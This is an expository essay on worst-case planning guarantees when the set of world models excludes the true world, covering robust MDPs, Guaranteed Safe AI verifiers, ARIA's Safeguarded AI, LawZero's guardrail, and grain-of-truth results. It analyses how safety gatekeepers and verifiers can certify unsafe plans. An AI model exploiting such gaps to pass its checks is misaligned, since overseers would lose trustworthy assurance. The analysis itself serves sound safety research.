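# Worst-case guarantees when the set of world models leaves out the true world

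## What a worst-case planner promises

A worst-case planner chooses what to do when nobody knows which of several descriptions of the world is right. For each plan, it calculates how well the plan would do under every description and keeps the lowest score. It then carries out the plan whose lowest score is highest. Operations researchers have studied problems of this kind as robust Markov decision processes since the mid-2000s. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same method to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm, because it guarantees that the chosen plan will do no worse in reality than the least favourable description predicts.

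The guarantee requires the list of descriptions to cover the real world. The real world will usually be missing from the list, because it is so much larger than anything people can write down or train. How much of the guarantee remains in that case depends on what "cover" means and on which plans the procedure tends to pick.

### Models, plans and values

A *world model* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation or state, given the history so far and the action taken. A *plan*, called a policy in the technical literature, is a rule for choosing actions from the history. Together they determine the probability of every possible sequence of events, since the plan determines how each action is chosen and the model gives the probabilities of what follows. If each step has a numerical reward, the *value* of the plan under that model is the expected total reward. In *Robust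 Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

One of his examples has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. The process returns to the start from both the good and the bad state. With γ = 0.9, the plan "always action 1" has a value of 4.74 if p is 1 and 0 if p is 0.

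Now suppose the planner knows only that p is either 1 or 0. The *model set* (also called the hypothesis class or uncertainty set) is the collection of world models over which the planner takes the worst case, and here it contains two models. The *guaranteed value* of a plan is its lowest value under any model in the set. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" each have a guaranteed value of 0. Tossing a coin to choose the action at every visit to the start is worth 2.37 under both models. Tossing the coin only at the first visit, then using whichever action the first try showed to be good, is worth 4.29 under both models. No plan has a higher guaranteed value, because no plan has a better than even chance of succeeding on the first try under both models, and this one never fails afterwards. The *maximin rule* picks the plan with the highest guaranteed value, so it selects this one. In symbols,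 the rule picks the plan π that maximizes the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in M, where M is the model set and V(π, ν) is the value of π under model ν.

A Bayesian would instead give each model a weight and average. The maximin rule is for cases where nobody can justify the weights, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The standard mathematical object for these cases is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that every weighted mixture of two members is also a member. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so that (at least when there are finitely many outcomes) some member attains the lowest value. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the minimum. If one model gives a plan 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, any mixture gives something in between, and the minimum stays at 0.5. So a planner's guarantee from two models also holds in every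 world that amounts to a lottery between them, but it doesn't extend to a world unlike either.

### When the guarantee holds and when it fails

Write μ for the *true world*, the process that in fact produces the outcomes. The guarantee is that if μ is in M, then for every plan π

V(π, μ) ≥ the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in M.

This holds because μ is one of the models over which the minimum is taken, and a minimum is never larger than any of the values being compared.

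That line does not depend on how the planner found the plan, how much data it had or how clever it is, which is a large part of the appeal. The guarantee is about an expected value, so a single run can still turn out worse. For safety, a convenient choice is to give a run a reward of 1 if nothing harmful happens in it and 0 otherwise. The value of a plan is then the probability of a harmless run, and its guaranteed value is a lower bound on that probability.

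The guarantee depends on the true world μ being in the model set, a condition called *membership*, or realizability. The following table has two models, three plans and a true world that matches neither model.

| Plan | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Guaranteed value | True value | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
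| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

A plan's *optimism gap* is its guaranteed value minus its true value, and the guarantee is false when the gap is positive. The planner picks C because it has the highest guaranteed value, 0.7. If these values are probabilities of a harmless run, the planner has a proof that C is safe at least 70% of the time, but C is in fact certain to do harm.

The guarantee holds for plans A and B even though the true world is not in the set of models. For the guarantee to hold, a plan needs only one model that predicts a value no higher than the true one, a weaker condition called one-sided coverage. Checking the guarantee on a randomly drawn plan would probably be reassuring, but the planner doesn't choose at random, and only the gap for the plan it carries out matters.

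A planner that averaged the two models with equal weights would also choose C, at 0.75 against 0.55 for each of the others, so the maximin rule is not particularly to blame. A planner that used model 1 alone would have chosen B and got 0.6. Adding model 2 to the set can only lower a plan's guaranteed value, and in that sense it makes the planner more cautious. But it lowers B's value a lot and C's very little, so the planner switches to C, the plan both models are wrong about.

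These invented numbers show only that such a thing can happen. The machine with the good and bad states suggests how. Both of its models assume that p is fixed. Suppose that in the true world the two actions swap effects once, just after the first try. The maximin plan has by then settled on what is now the wrong action, so its true value is 0.45, although its guarantee was 4.29. The plan that tosses a coin every time still gets its guaranteed 2.37. The maximin plan had the higher guarantee because it relied on p staying fixed, as both models assumed.

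### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs that rely on guarantees of this sort to show that a system is safe. Testing can miss failures, and the inputs a system meets in use may differ from those in the tests. So they want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which they build from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, in a form people can check.

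One of their examples is a system that screens requests to synthesise DNA and other molecules. Its specification is to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and its world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the system has to show that the risk stays below a set bound.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows the world model to be a single model, a distribution over models or a set of them. Using a set introduces worst-case reasoning. The paper recommends a set for human behaviour, where an accurate model that people can also read may be out of reach. The world model then lists a range of ways each person might behave, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for all of them. The paper's definition of a "guaranteed safe" system also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and,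 where feasible, to overestimate the range of effects.

A verifier that accepts or rejects plans is not itself a planner, but an AI system that proposes plans until one passes, or searches for the one with the best certified value, is choosing by guaranteed value. Plan C is therefore a danger for that system too.

If the set of models leaves out the true world, the guarantee may be false even when the specification is right and the verifier finds the exact minimum over the set. A badly written specification accepts the wrong outcomes even if the world is modelled perfectly, and a verifier that fails to compute the minimum, for example because it skips a model or stops searching too early, gives a wrong figure even if the set contains the true world.

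Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real case of the missing world, though they don't call it that. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a correct proof about the program can leave out.

How much a model set must contain depends on the subject. The paper ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The true world is then always covered, but the only guarantees left are those that hold in all possible worlds. The paper suggests that engineers might treat a system's sensors this way and concedes that social phenomena do not allow such rigour.

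To the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should represent its own uncertainty. The verifier can then take this into account, so that an unreliable model yields a weaker guarantee. In their simplest example, a plan provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. But someone has to supply ε from outside the model, and it has to hold for the steps of the plan that the system actually selected. An error rate measured across ordinary plans isn't enough, because it would have looked acceptable in the table too.

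They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems plausible, but it shows only that good models could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous system itself, and not that the verifier's set contains one. Finally, they reply that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to prefer the framework to one with unstated assumptions, but the stated assumptions could still be false. Partly for this reason, they propose that a monitor compare observations with the model while the system runs, and that a backup controller take over when the two disagree.

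### The programmes in 2026

The main public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024, and was its first director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work, both physical and digital, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one of nine applications teams, whose task was to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had held back from using AI methods of this kind because the methods lacked safety guarantees.

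The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that it no longer made sense to pay a dedicated team to develop capabilities that would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a political reason as well in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026): timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and was still accepting proposals in the autumn of 2026.

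Model sets remain on the research agenda. Ammann wants the toolkit to handle Knightian as well as Bayesian uncertainty, and to move from probabilistic models to "imprecise" ones, a category that includes credal sets. But the first demonstrations will mostly concern software, where the model has to describe comparatively little of the world. They should provide more evidence about whether AI can write proofs at scale than about whether anyone can build a set of models that covers a power grid and its users.

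The other large effort is LawZero, a non-profit launched in June 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework. It is developing a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own and can serve as a guardrail for AI agents by blocking actions it considers too likely to cause harm. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The system is still at the research stage. When LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in July, it said they would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The guardrail uses a *posterior*, the weights that Bayes' rule gives to the models after the data have been seen, instead of the minimum a worst-case planner would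 use. It still depends on the models, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states its bound on harm relative to the posterior, not the true world.

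## What it takes for a set of models to cover the truth

A set of models that leaves out the true world can still support a useful guarantee, depending on how the true world relates to the set. The true world may be in the set, be close to a member, be a random mixture of members, or agree with the set at each step. Even if none of these holds, the chosen plan may do no worse in the true world than some member predicts.

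### Membership

The true world is a member of the set if one of the models gives exactly the true probability of every next observation, after every history and every action. For example, if the model set for the machine with the good and the bad state consists of p = 0 and p = 1, a real machine with p = 1 is a member, but one with p = 0.999 is not, even though it would usually take hundreds of tries to tell the two apart.

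Researchers who estimate their models from data usually make the set large enough to contain the true transition probabilities with high confidence, such as 95% (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019, *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*). The guarantee then holds with at least the same confidence, because it is true whenever the set contains the true probabilities, and sometimes when it doesn't. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise. The argument assumes that the list of states is fixed and that the data come from a single, unchanging model.

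Two sets with the same chance of containing the truth can give very different guarantees. In RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, Russel and colleagues compared two sets at 95% confidence. One treated errors about all next states alike and gave a guaranteed return of 2,278. The other allowed less error for next states with unusually high or low values and more for the rest, and gave a guaranteed return of 21,591. A set can therefore make the guarantee needlessly low by including models that are pessimistic about what the plan depends on, when the data support those models no more than others.

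### Closeness

If no model is exactly right, one might still be nearly right. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that some model ν in the set stays within ε of the true world μ in this sense, at every step, after every history and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every plan π

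|V(π, ν) − V(π, μ)| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

We can prove this by running the two worlds side by side under the same plan, with their random draws matched as far as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most ε. If they separate on the way to step t, each reward from then on differs by at most 1, for a discounted total of at most γ^t/(1 − γ). Multiplying by ε and summing over t = 1, 2, 3, … gives the bound.

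With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An ε of 0.001 then allows an error of up to 9.9, and an ε of 0.01 allows an error of up to 99, so the bound rules out almost nothing at that ε.

Even a simple example can produce errors of the same order as these figures. Suppose a model describes a pump that earns a reward of 1 at every step and never breaks, so that running it is worth 100. The real pump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking for good after each step. Its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 91.0, so the model is off by 9.0. If the chance is one in a hundred, the true value is 50.3 and the error is 49.7. The bound of 99 is about twice as large because it keeps adding the chance that the model and the real world separate, even after they have already separated. Removing this double counting gives a bound of γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)), which exactly equals the error for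 the pump.

Having a model close to the true world is therefore not enough for the original guarantee. A planner whose only model is the unbreakable pump guarantees a value of 100 but gets 91. With a close model, the true value can fall below the guaranteed value, but by at most γε/(1 − γ)². If the set contains the true world, ε is 0 and the original guarantee holds.

The condition also requires a single model to be close to the true world after every history that the plan can reach, including histories that nobody has observed. A model with an average error of 0.001 on recorded data may have a far larger error after some of these histories.

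### Mixtures

A mixture of models is a world in which one model is picked at random before the start, with fixed probabilities, and everything afterwards follows that model. The planner isn't told which model was picked. If model i is picked with probability wᵢ, the probability of each complete history is the average of its probabilities under the models, with weights wᵢ. Expected total reward is an average over complete histories, so a plan's value in the mixture is the same weighted average of its values under the models. An average is never below the lowest value in it, so the guarantee holds in the mixture for every plan.

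Suppose a clinic has one model for each of two types of patient. Its patients are a mix of both types in unknown proportions, and no test can tell the types apart. Neither model describes the next patient correctly, since each assumes that the type is certain. But if a treatment plan is guaranteed to achieve at least a certain value under both models, it will achieve at least that value on average across the patients, whatever the proportions.

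The draw has to happen only once, before the first try. Suppose a coin decides then whether the machine has p = 0 or p = 1. The maximin plan, which tosses a coin only for its first action, still gets its guaranteed 4.29. If a fresh coin instead decides at every visit to the start, the machine has p = 1/2, every plan is worth 2.37, and the guarantee of 4.29 fails.

A plan's value at p = 1/2 need not lie between its values at p = 0 and p = 1, so a guarantee for those two models may not hold at p = 1/2. In an exercise by Grand-Clément, the worst transition probability lies strictly between the two extremes. An equal mixture of p = 0 and p = 1 also makes different predictions from p = 1/2. Before the first try, the mixture gives each outcome a probability of one half, but after that try it is certain of all the later outcomes. In general, a mixture's one-step predictions are weighted averages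 of its members' predictions, and Bayes' rule changes the weights as the history grows.

### Step-by-step coverage

The world where a fresh coin decides at every visit suggests another way to build the set. For each state s and action a, one can list the possible distributions over the next state, P(s, a), instead of listing whole worlds. Robust Markov decision processes usually use sets of this form. The literature calls them (s, a)-rectangular because the choices for different states and actions combine freely, like the coordinates of points in a rectangle.

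The planner can then compute a plan's guaranteed value backwards. At each step, it adds the reward to γ times the lowest expected value of what follows under any distribution in P(s, a). Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, apply this to whole histories, so the worst distribution may differ each time the process returns to the same state.

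A set of this kind covers far more than the worlds with fixed transition probabilities that it most naturally describes. The guarantee holds for every plan if, after every history that ends in state s and for every action a, the true distribution of the next state lies in P(s, a). That distribution may depend on the entire history, even in ways that no one has modelled.

The proof cuts the run off after T steps and works backward. With no steps left, the true and guaranteed values are both 0. Now suppose the true value is at least the guaranteed value whenever k steps are left, and consider a history with k + 1 steps left. The reward for the next action is the same in both calculations. The true calculation then averages the continuation values with a distribution from P(s, a), while the guaranteed one uses the distribution from P(s, a) that gives the lowest average. The true continuation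 values are also at least as high, by assumption. So the true value is at least the guaranteed value with k + 1 steps left and, by induction, at the start of the run. The discounted rewards after step T total at most γ^T/(1 − γ), which goes to 0 as T grows.

The guarantee therefore still holds when a part wears out or an opponent learns, as long as the probabilities at each step stay within the allowed range. The world in which the machine's two actions swap effects after the first try is neither a mixture of p = 0 and p = 1 nor close to either, and the plan with a guarantee of 4.29 earned only 0.45 in it. If the set allows p to be 0 or 1 afresh at every visit, that plan's guarantee drops to 0.45, which matches what it earned. The planner would then toss a coin at every visit instead, for a guaranteed 2.37.

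The guarantee is now true but lower. Massas and Indelman point out that allowing free combinations enlarges the set, and a larger set can only lower the minimum. In the machine, the drop from 4.29 to 2.37 still depends on one action leading to the good state whenever the other leads to the bad one. If the set is separate for each action as well as each state, that link is gone, so both actions can lead to the bad state at once and every plan has a guaranteed value of 0.

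Links between states are lost in the same way. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the planner acts only once, starting from either of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the better action gives an average reward of 1 − p. In the second, one action gives 0 and the other gives 2p − 1. The value of p is unknown but the same in both states. If the planner takes the better action in the first state and tosses a coin to choose an action in the second, the expected reward is 0.25 for every p, because any change in p raises the expected reward in one state by as much as it lowers it in the other. If the set allows a separate p for each state, no plan has a guaranteed value above 0.

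One reason to accept this loss is computational. Grand-Clément proves that for a general convex set, even deciding whether a given plan's worst-case value falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for all such sets. The proof shows that a fast method for this question would also determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. When the set is separate for each state, the backward calculation makes the problem manageable. This probably explains why separate sets are popular better than their extra coverage does.

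Whether a set of models covers the truth depends on which minimum the planner computes. At every step of the swapping world, either p = 0 or p = 1 is exactly right. But a planner that takes the minimum over two fixed machines, one with p = 0 throughout and one with p = 1 throughout, still gets 4.29, which is false. The models cover this world when the planner lets the worst case change from step to step.

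A planner that does so also covers mixtures, because a mixture's one-step predictions are averages of its members' predictions, and an average can't have a lower expected value than the lowest of them. It can also cover a true world that stays within ε of some model by allowing, at each step, every distribution within ε of that model's prediction. For the pump that breaks one time in a thousand, this lowers the guarantee from 100 to 91.0, the true value.

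### One-sided coverage of the chosen plan

All of these conditions constrain the true world as a whole. The guarantee is only about one number for one plan, and it holds if and only if at least one model doesn't overestimate that plan, which is one-sided coverage. Membership and mixture coverage each imply one-sided coverage, and so does step-by-step coverage if the planner also computes its minimum step by step. Closeness doesn't imply it, as the pump example shows.

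Conversely, one-sided coverage implies very little about the models. Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with true probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the only model gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. All three of the model's probabilities are wrong, and the total variation distance is 0.3. Under one plan, the states are worth 0, 5 and 10. The model predicts 5.5 and the truth is 6, so the guarantee holds. Another plan takes the same action but continues differently, making the states worth 10, 0 and 5. The model now predicts 5 and the truth is 2.5, so the same errors make the guarantee false.

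Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, turn this into a condition that can be checked one step at a time. Let v(s) be the guaranteed value of the chosen plan from state s onwards. For the action the plan takes at each state, the lowest average that the set allows for v over the next states must be no higher than the average under the true probabilities. If this holds at every state, then v(s) is never higher than the plan's true value from s.

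The proof replaces the worst case with the truth one step at a time. It starts by using the true probabilities for the first step only and v from then on. By assumption, the result is at least v. Using the true probabilities for the second step as well can't lower it, and neither can any further replacement. In the limit, every step uses the true probabilities, so the result is the plan's true value, which is therefore at least v.

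The guarantee only requires the set to contain, for each state and the action taken there, some distribution under which the average of v is no higher than it is under the true probabilities. The set can therefore leave out the true probabilities themselves. Petrik and Russell conclude that a set built to contain them is larger than necessary, because it gives a guarantee for every plan at once while the planner carries out only one.

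They tested this on a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets for each sample size and a target of 95% confidence. Sets built for membership never gave a false guarantee, although the target allowed one in twenty. Sets built for one-sided coverage gave false guarantees about 5% of the time, as intended, and their guaranteed values were closer to the best achievable value. In two larger problems, neither kind of set gave a false guarantee, so even the smaller, one-sided sets were more conservative than necessary.

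In the five-state tests, however, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that their method used, so the 5% applies to a planner whose prior is correct. Their theorem has the same limit because its confidence level is a probability under the posterior, so the prior still has to contain the truth even though the set of models no longer has to.

Building the set is also circular, because the set determines v and v determines which distributions count as pessimistic. Their algorithm alternates between computing a plan and enlarging the set to protect it. It may never settle, because protecting the current plan can make the planner switch to another that the set may not yet protect. In that case, they suggest returning to a membership set for the states and actions that still fail the test.

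To avoid this, one could require one-sided coverage of every plan. With finitely many models, this is possible exactly when some single mixture of them overestimates no plan, though the mixture can be wrong about everything else. This follows from the minimax theorem because, as Grand-Clément proves, the combinations of values that plans can achieve under several models form a convex set. No such mixture exists in the table of plans A, B and C, since both models overestimate C.

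### What a ball around one model leaves out

Many planners start with a best estimate, the *nominal model*, and allow every distribution within some distance of its one-step predictions. This set is called a ball, and the distance is its radius. Balls make step-by-step coverage easy to set up, but which worlds they cover depends heavily on how one measures distance.

Suppose the nominal model predicts that an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. A third state, C, is on the list of states but has probability zero. A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and C is worth 0, so the nominal value is 9.8. The true probabilities are 0.85 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C, so the true value is 9.3.

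The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of a distribution p from the nominal distribution q is the sum of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) over all states s. If q(s) is zero and p(s) is not, the sum is infinite. A ball with a finite radius therefore excludes every distribution that gives C a positive probability. Enlarging the ball only moves more probability from A to B, and no radius brings the guaranteed value below 8. Here a radius of about 0.23 would lower it to 9.3, and the guarantee would then be true because the ball includes distributions that overstate the probability of B. If C had a probability of 0.3 and A only 0.6, the true value would be 6.8, and no radius would make the guarantee true.

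This depends on the order of the two distributions. If p and q are exchanged in the formula, the divergence stays finite when p allows something new. Another remedy is to give every listed state a small nominal probability. The ball can then include the state, but it needs a larger radius when the state's nominal probability is lower. Raising a state's probability to 1% takes a radius of about 0.014 if its nominal probability is one in a thousand, and about 0.082 if it is one in a million.

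The definition of a total variation ball includes no such restriction. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from A to C, which gives a guaranteed value of 8.8, below the true value of 9.3. But some planners add the restriction. For example, Massas and Indelman use total variation sets in which a state with nominal probability zero must keep probability zero. With the same radius, the worst case then moves 0.1 from A to B, and the guarantee is false because its value of 9.6 is above the true value.

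Massas and Indelman's planner searches a tree of possible futures. To compute its lower bound, it assigns the lowest possible reward to outcomes that the search hasn't sampled yet. The "deterministic guarantees" of the title are bounds on the worst-case value over the set, so they don't extend to outcomes that the nominal model rules out. Massas and Indelman tested the planner on Frozen Lake, a grid where a walker can slip and fall into holes. The true probability of slipping was 0.05, and the planner assumed values from 0.01 to 0.6. When it looked 11 steps ahead, its returns stayed near the maximum for assumed values up to 0.5, while those of an ordinary tree search fell sharply. This is good evidence that the method copes with wrong probabilities. But the sets they chose always contained the true probabilities, so the walker never slipped to a place that the nominal model had ruled out.

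Petrik and Russell made a similar choice in some of their comparisons. To keep one kind of set from being too conservative, they treated every transition missing from the data as impossible. This raises the guaranteed value and is reasonable if most transitions really are impossible, but it also rules out possible transitions that haven't happened yet.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) keeps the full total variation ball, in which any state on the list can receive probability. The worst case then depends on the worst of all the states, which is generally too hard to find when there are many. The paper avoids this search by assuming a fail state that no action can leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, no state can be worse. At every step, the worst case moves as much probability as the radius allows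 from the best outcomes to the fail state.

This set covers many possible worlds, so the guarantees it gives are weak. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, every plan, even a perfectly safe one, has a guaranteed value of at most 50.3 out of 100, because the calculation includes a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step.

*Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest total, over all ways of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. If a nominal model predicts that a robot arm will stop at exactly 10 centimetres and it really stops at 10.01, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 centimetres. A small Wasserstein ball therefore covers new outcomes that are close to expected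 ones.

A ball can exclude the true distribution when outcomes are far apart. Place A, B and C on a line at positions 0, 1 and 20. Moving a probability of 0.05 from A to C shifts the distribution by a distance of 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the true distribution lies outside a ball of radius 0.1. Distributions in the ball can give C a probability of only about half a per cent. The worst case in the ball instead moves 0.1 from A to B, and the guaranteed value is again 9.6, which is false. Someone also has to decide what counts as near. Two DNA sequences that differ in a single letter are close by most measures, but one may be harmless and the other not.

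All of these balls redistribute probability only over a fixed list of states, but the fail state can stand in for states that aren't on the list. Suppose the true distribution gives some probability to unlisted states, and moving that probability to the fail state would give a distribution inside the ball. If this holds at every step, one-sided coverage follows for every plan, because the fail state is worth 0 and no unlisted state can be worth less. A ball loses this protection if it keeps the fail state at probability zero because the nominal model does.

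## Why the true world is usually missing, and what the data then do

A fail state covers outcomes that nobody listed, but it lowers the guaranteed value of every plan. Including the true world in the model set would be better. This is probably impossible for an AI system that deals with people, markets and other AI systems, because the world is too complex to compute, contains the planner and others like it, and can produce events that nobody has thought of. Data only shift weight among the models already in the set, and they can shift it towards a model that is badly wrong about what happens next.

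### Complexity and unconceived alternatives

Even one busy street is hard to model with exact probabilities. The next frame from a camera above the street depends on the intentions of everyone in view, the traffic lights and what the drivers have just heard on the radio. The planner's computer is too small a part of the world to keep track of all this.

A world model only has to predict the planner's observations, so it can leave out details that have no lasting effect and still be exactly right. For example, a model that gives each side of a coin a probability of one half ignores the thumb and the air, but it can be right if each toss is as uncertain as the one before. But the wear in a pump carries over from one cycle to the next, and people remember how the planner treated them. A model that ignores these lasting effects will give the wrong probabilities after some histories, whatever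 its parameter values.

A modeller who has thought of wear and memory can at least try to add them. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. One of his cases is nineteenth-century heredity, where Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed such theories. Ruling out every known rival is therefore weak support for a fundamental theory, because the true theory may be one that nobody has considered. An engineering team's model set is also a list of known rivals. Stanford's argument is about theories of things that scientists can't observe directly, so it applies less strongly to a pump, whose ways of failing engineers have long catalogued, than to a society full of new AI systems.

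Bayesian philosophers of science can complete a list of theories by adding the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't provide one. Wesley Salmon proposed comparing the listed theories only with one another, since the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of their posteriors. That is enough for choosing between two theories, but a guarantee has to hold in the true world, even if that world isn't on the list. A worst-case planner can't add the catch-all to its set either, because it allows any outcome, including the complete failure of every plan, so every guaranteed value would drop to 0.

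### Including every computable world

A more ambitious reply is to include every world that a computer program could generate. If the laws of physics are computable, one of these programs gives exactly the right probabilities, whether or not anyone has thought of it. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be numbered, so a Bayesian can give each a positive weight. A common choice is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the program, so simpler worlds get more weight.

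Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify which ones. Researchers therefore often use a larger class, the *lower semicomputable* models. For each probability in such a model, a program produces lower bounds that rise toward it, but the bounds don't necessarily show how close they are. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, averages over all these models and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

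AIXI is outside this class. To choose between two actions, it must compare their values, and two rising series of lower bounds may never show which value is higher. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI is harder to compute than the worlds in its class, so the history of its actions and observations comes from a process outside the class. If a second AIXI acts in the same world, the first one's true world is also outside its class.

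This can make even very simple predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. In a world where each observation repeats the action just taken, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a repeat. The actions come from outside the class, and the models that fit them best need not include the rule that observations repeat actions. The proof uses worst-case sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the failure in deterministic worlds.

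Planners with limited computing power have the same problem. Suppose the set contains every program up to a certain length that chooses its next move within a million steps. A planner that runs all of these programs needs far more than a million steps, so a copy of the planner is too slow to be in the set.

### Planners in each other's worlds

Enlarging the class until it contains the planner doesn't work in general. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher uses a deterministic method that learns to predict every opponent in its class. If the class contained the method itself, it would normally also contain a slightly modified version that works out what the method will show and then shows the other side. The matcher would lose every round against this opponent,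 but it would also learn to predict the opponent and start winning, which is a contradiction.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Their proof assumes that each player gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain-of-truth problem* in game theory is to satisfy this assumption by finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe their opponents' strategies come from the class.

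Small classes of this kind exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by using one too. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the class.

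The contradiction in matching pennies arises only if the matcher is deterministic. If both players toss their coins, neither can exploit the other, and each can predict the other's probabilities correctly. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, turns this into a general method. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that any program can query. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

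A program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would therefore be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Leike and colleagues use the class of all worlds that a randomised program can compute with one such oracle. The Bayesian average over this class is itself in the class. A program with the oracle can also compute a best plan for any world in the class. To do so, it uses the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher value, which is the comparison that puts AIXI outside its own class. If the values are equal, either action will do. So a world that contains other Bayesian planners of the same kind is still in the class. No program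 can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but for at least one such oracle, a program can give answers that get ever closer to the right ones, without ever indicating how close they are.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they construct the missing class of strategies and prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. They also explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. For example, Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that players fail to learn if someone adds a small random amount to each reward, because two actions then almost never have exactly equal values and rational players stop randomising. The new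 class is countable, which excludes such arbitrary changes, and the oracle can make the values exactly equal.

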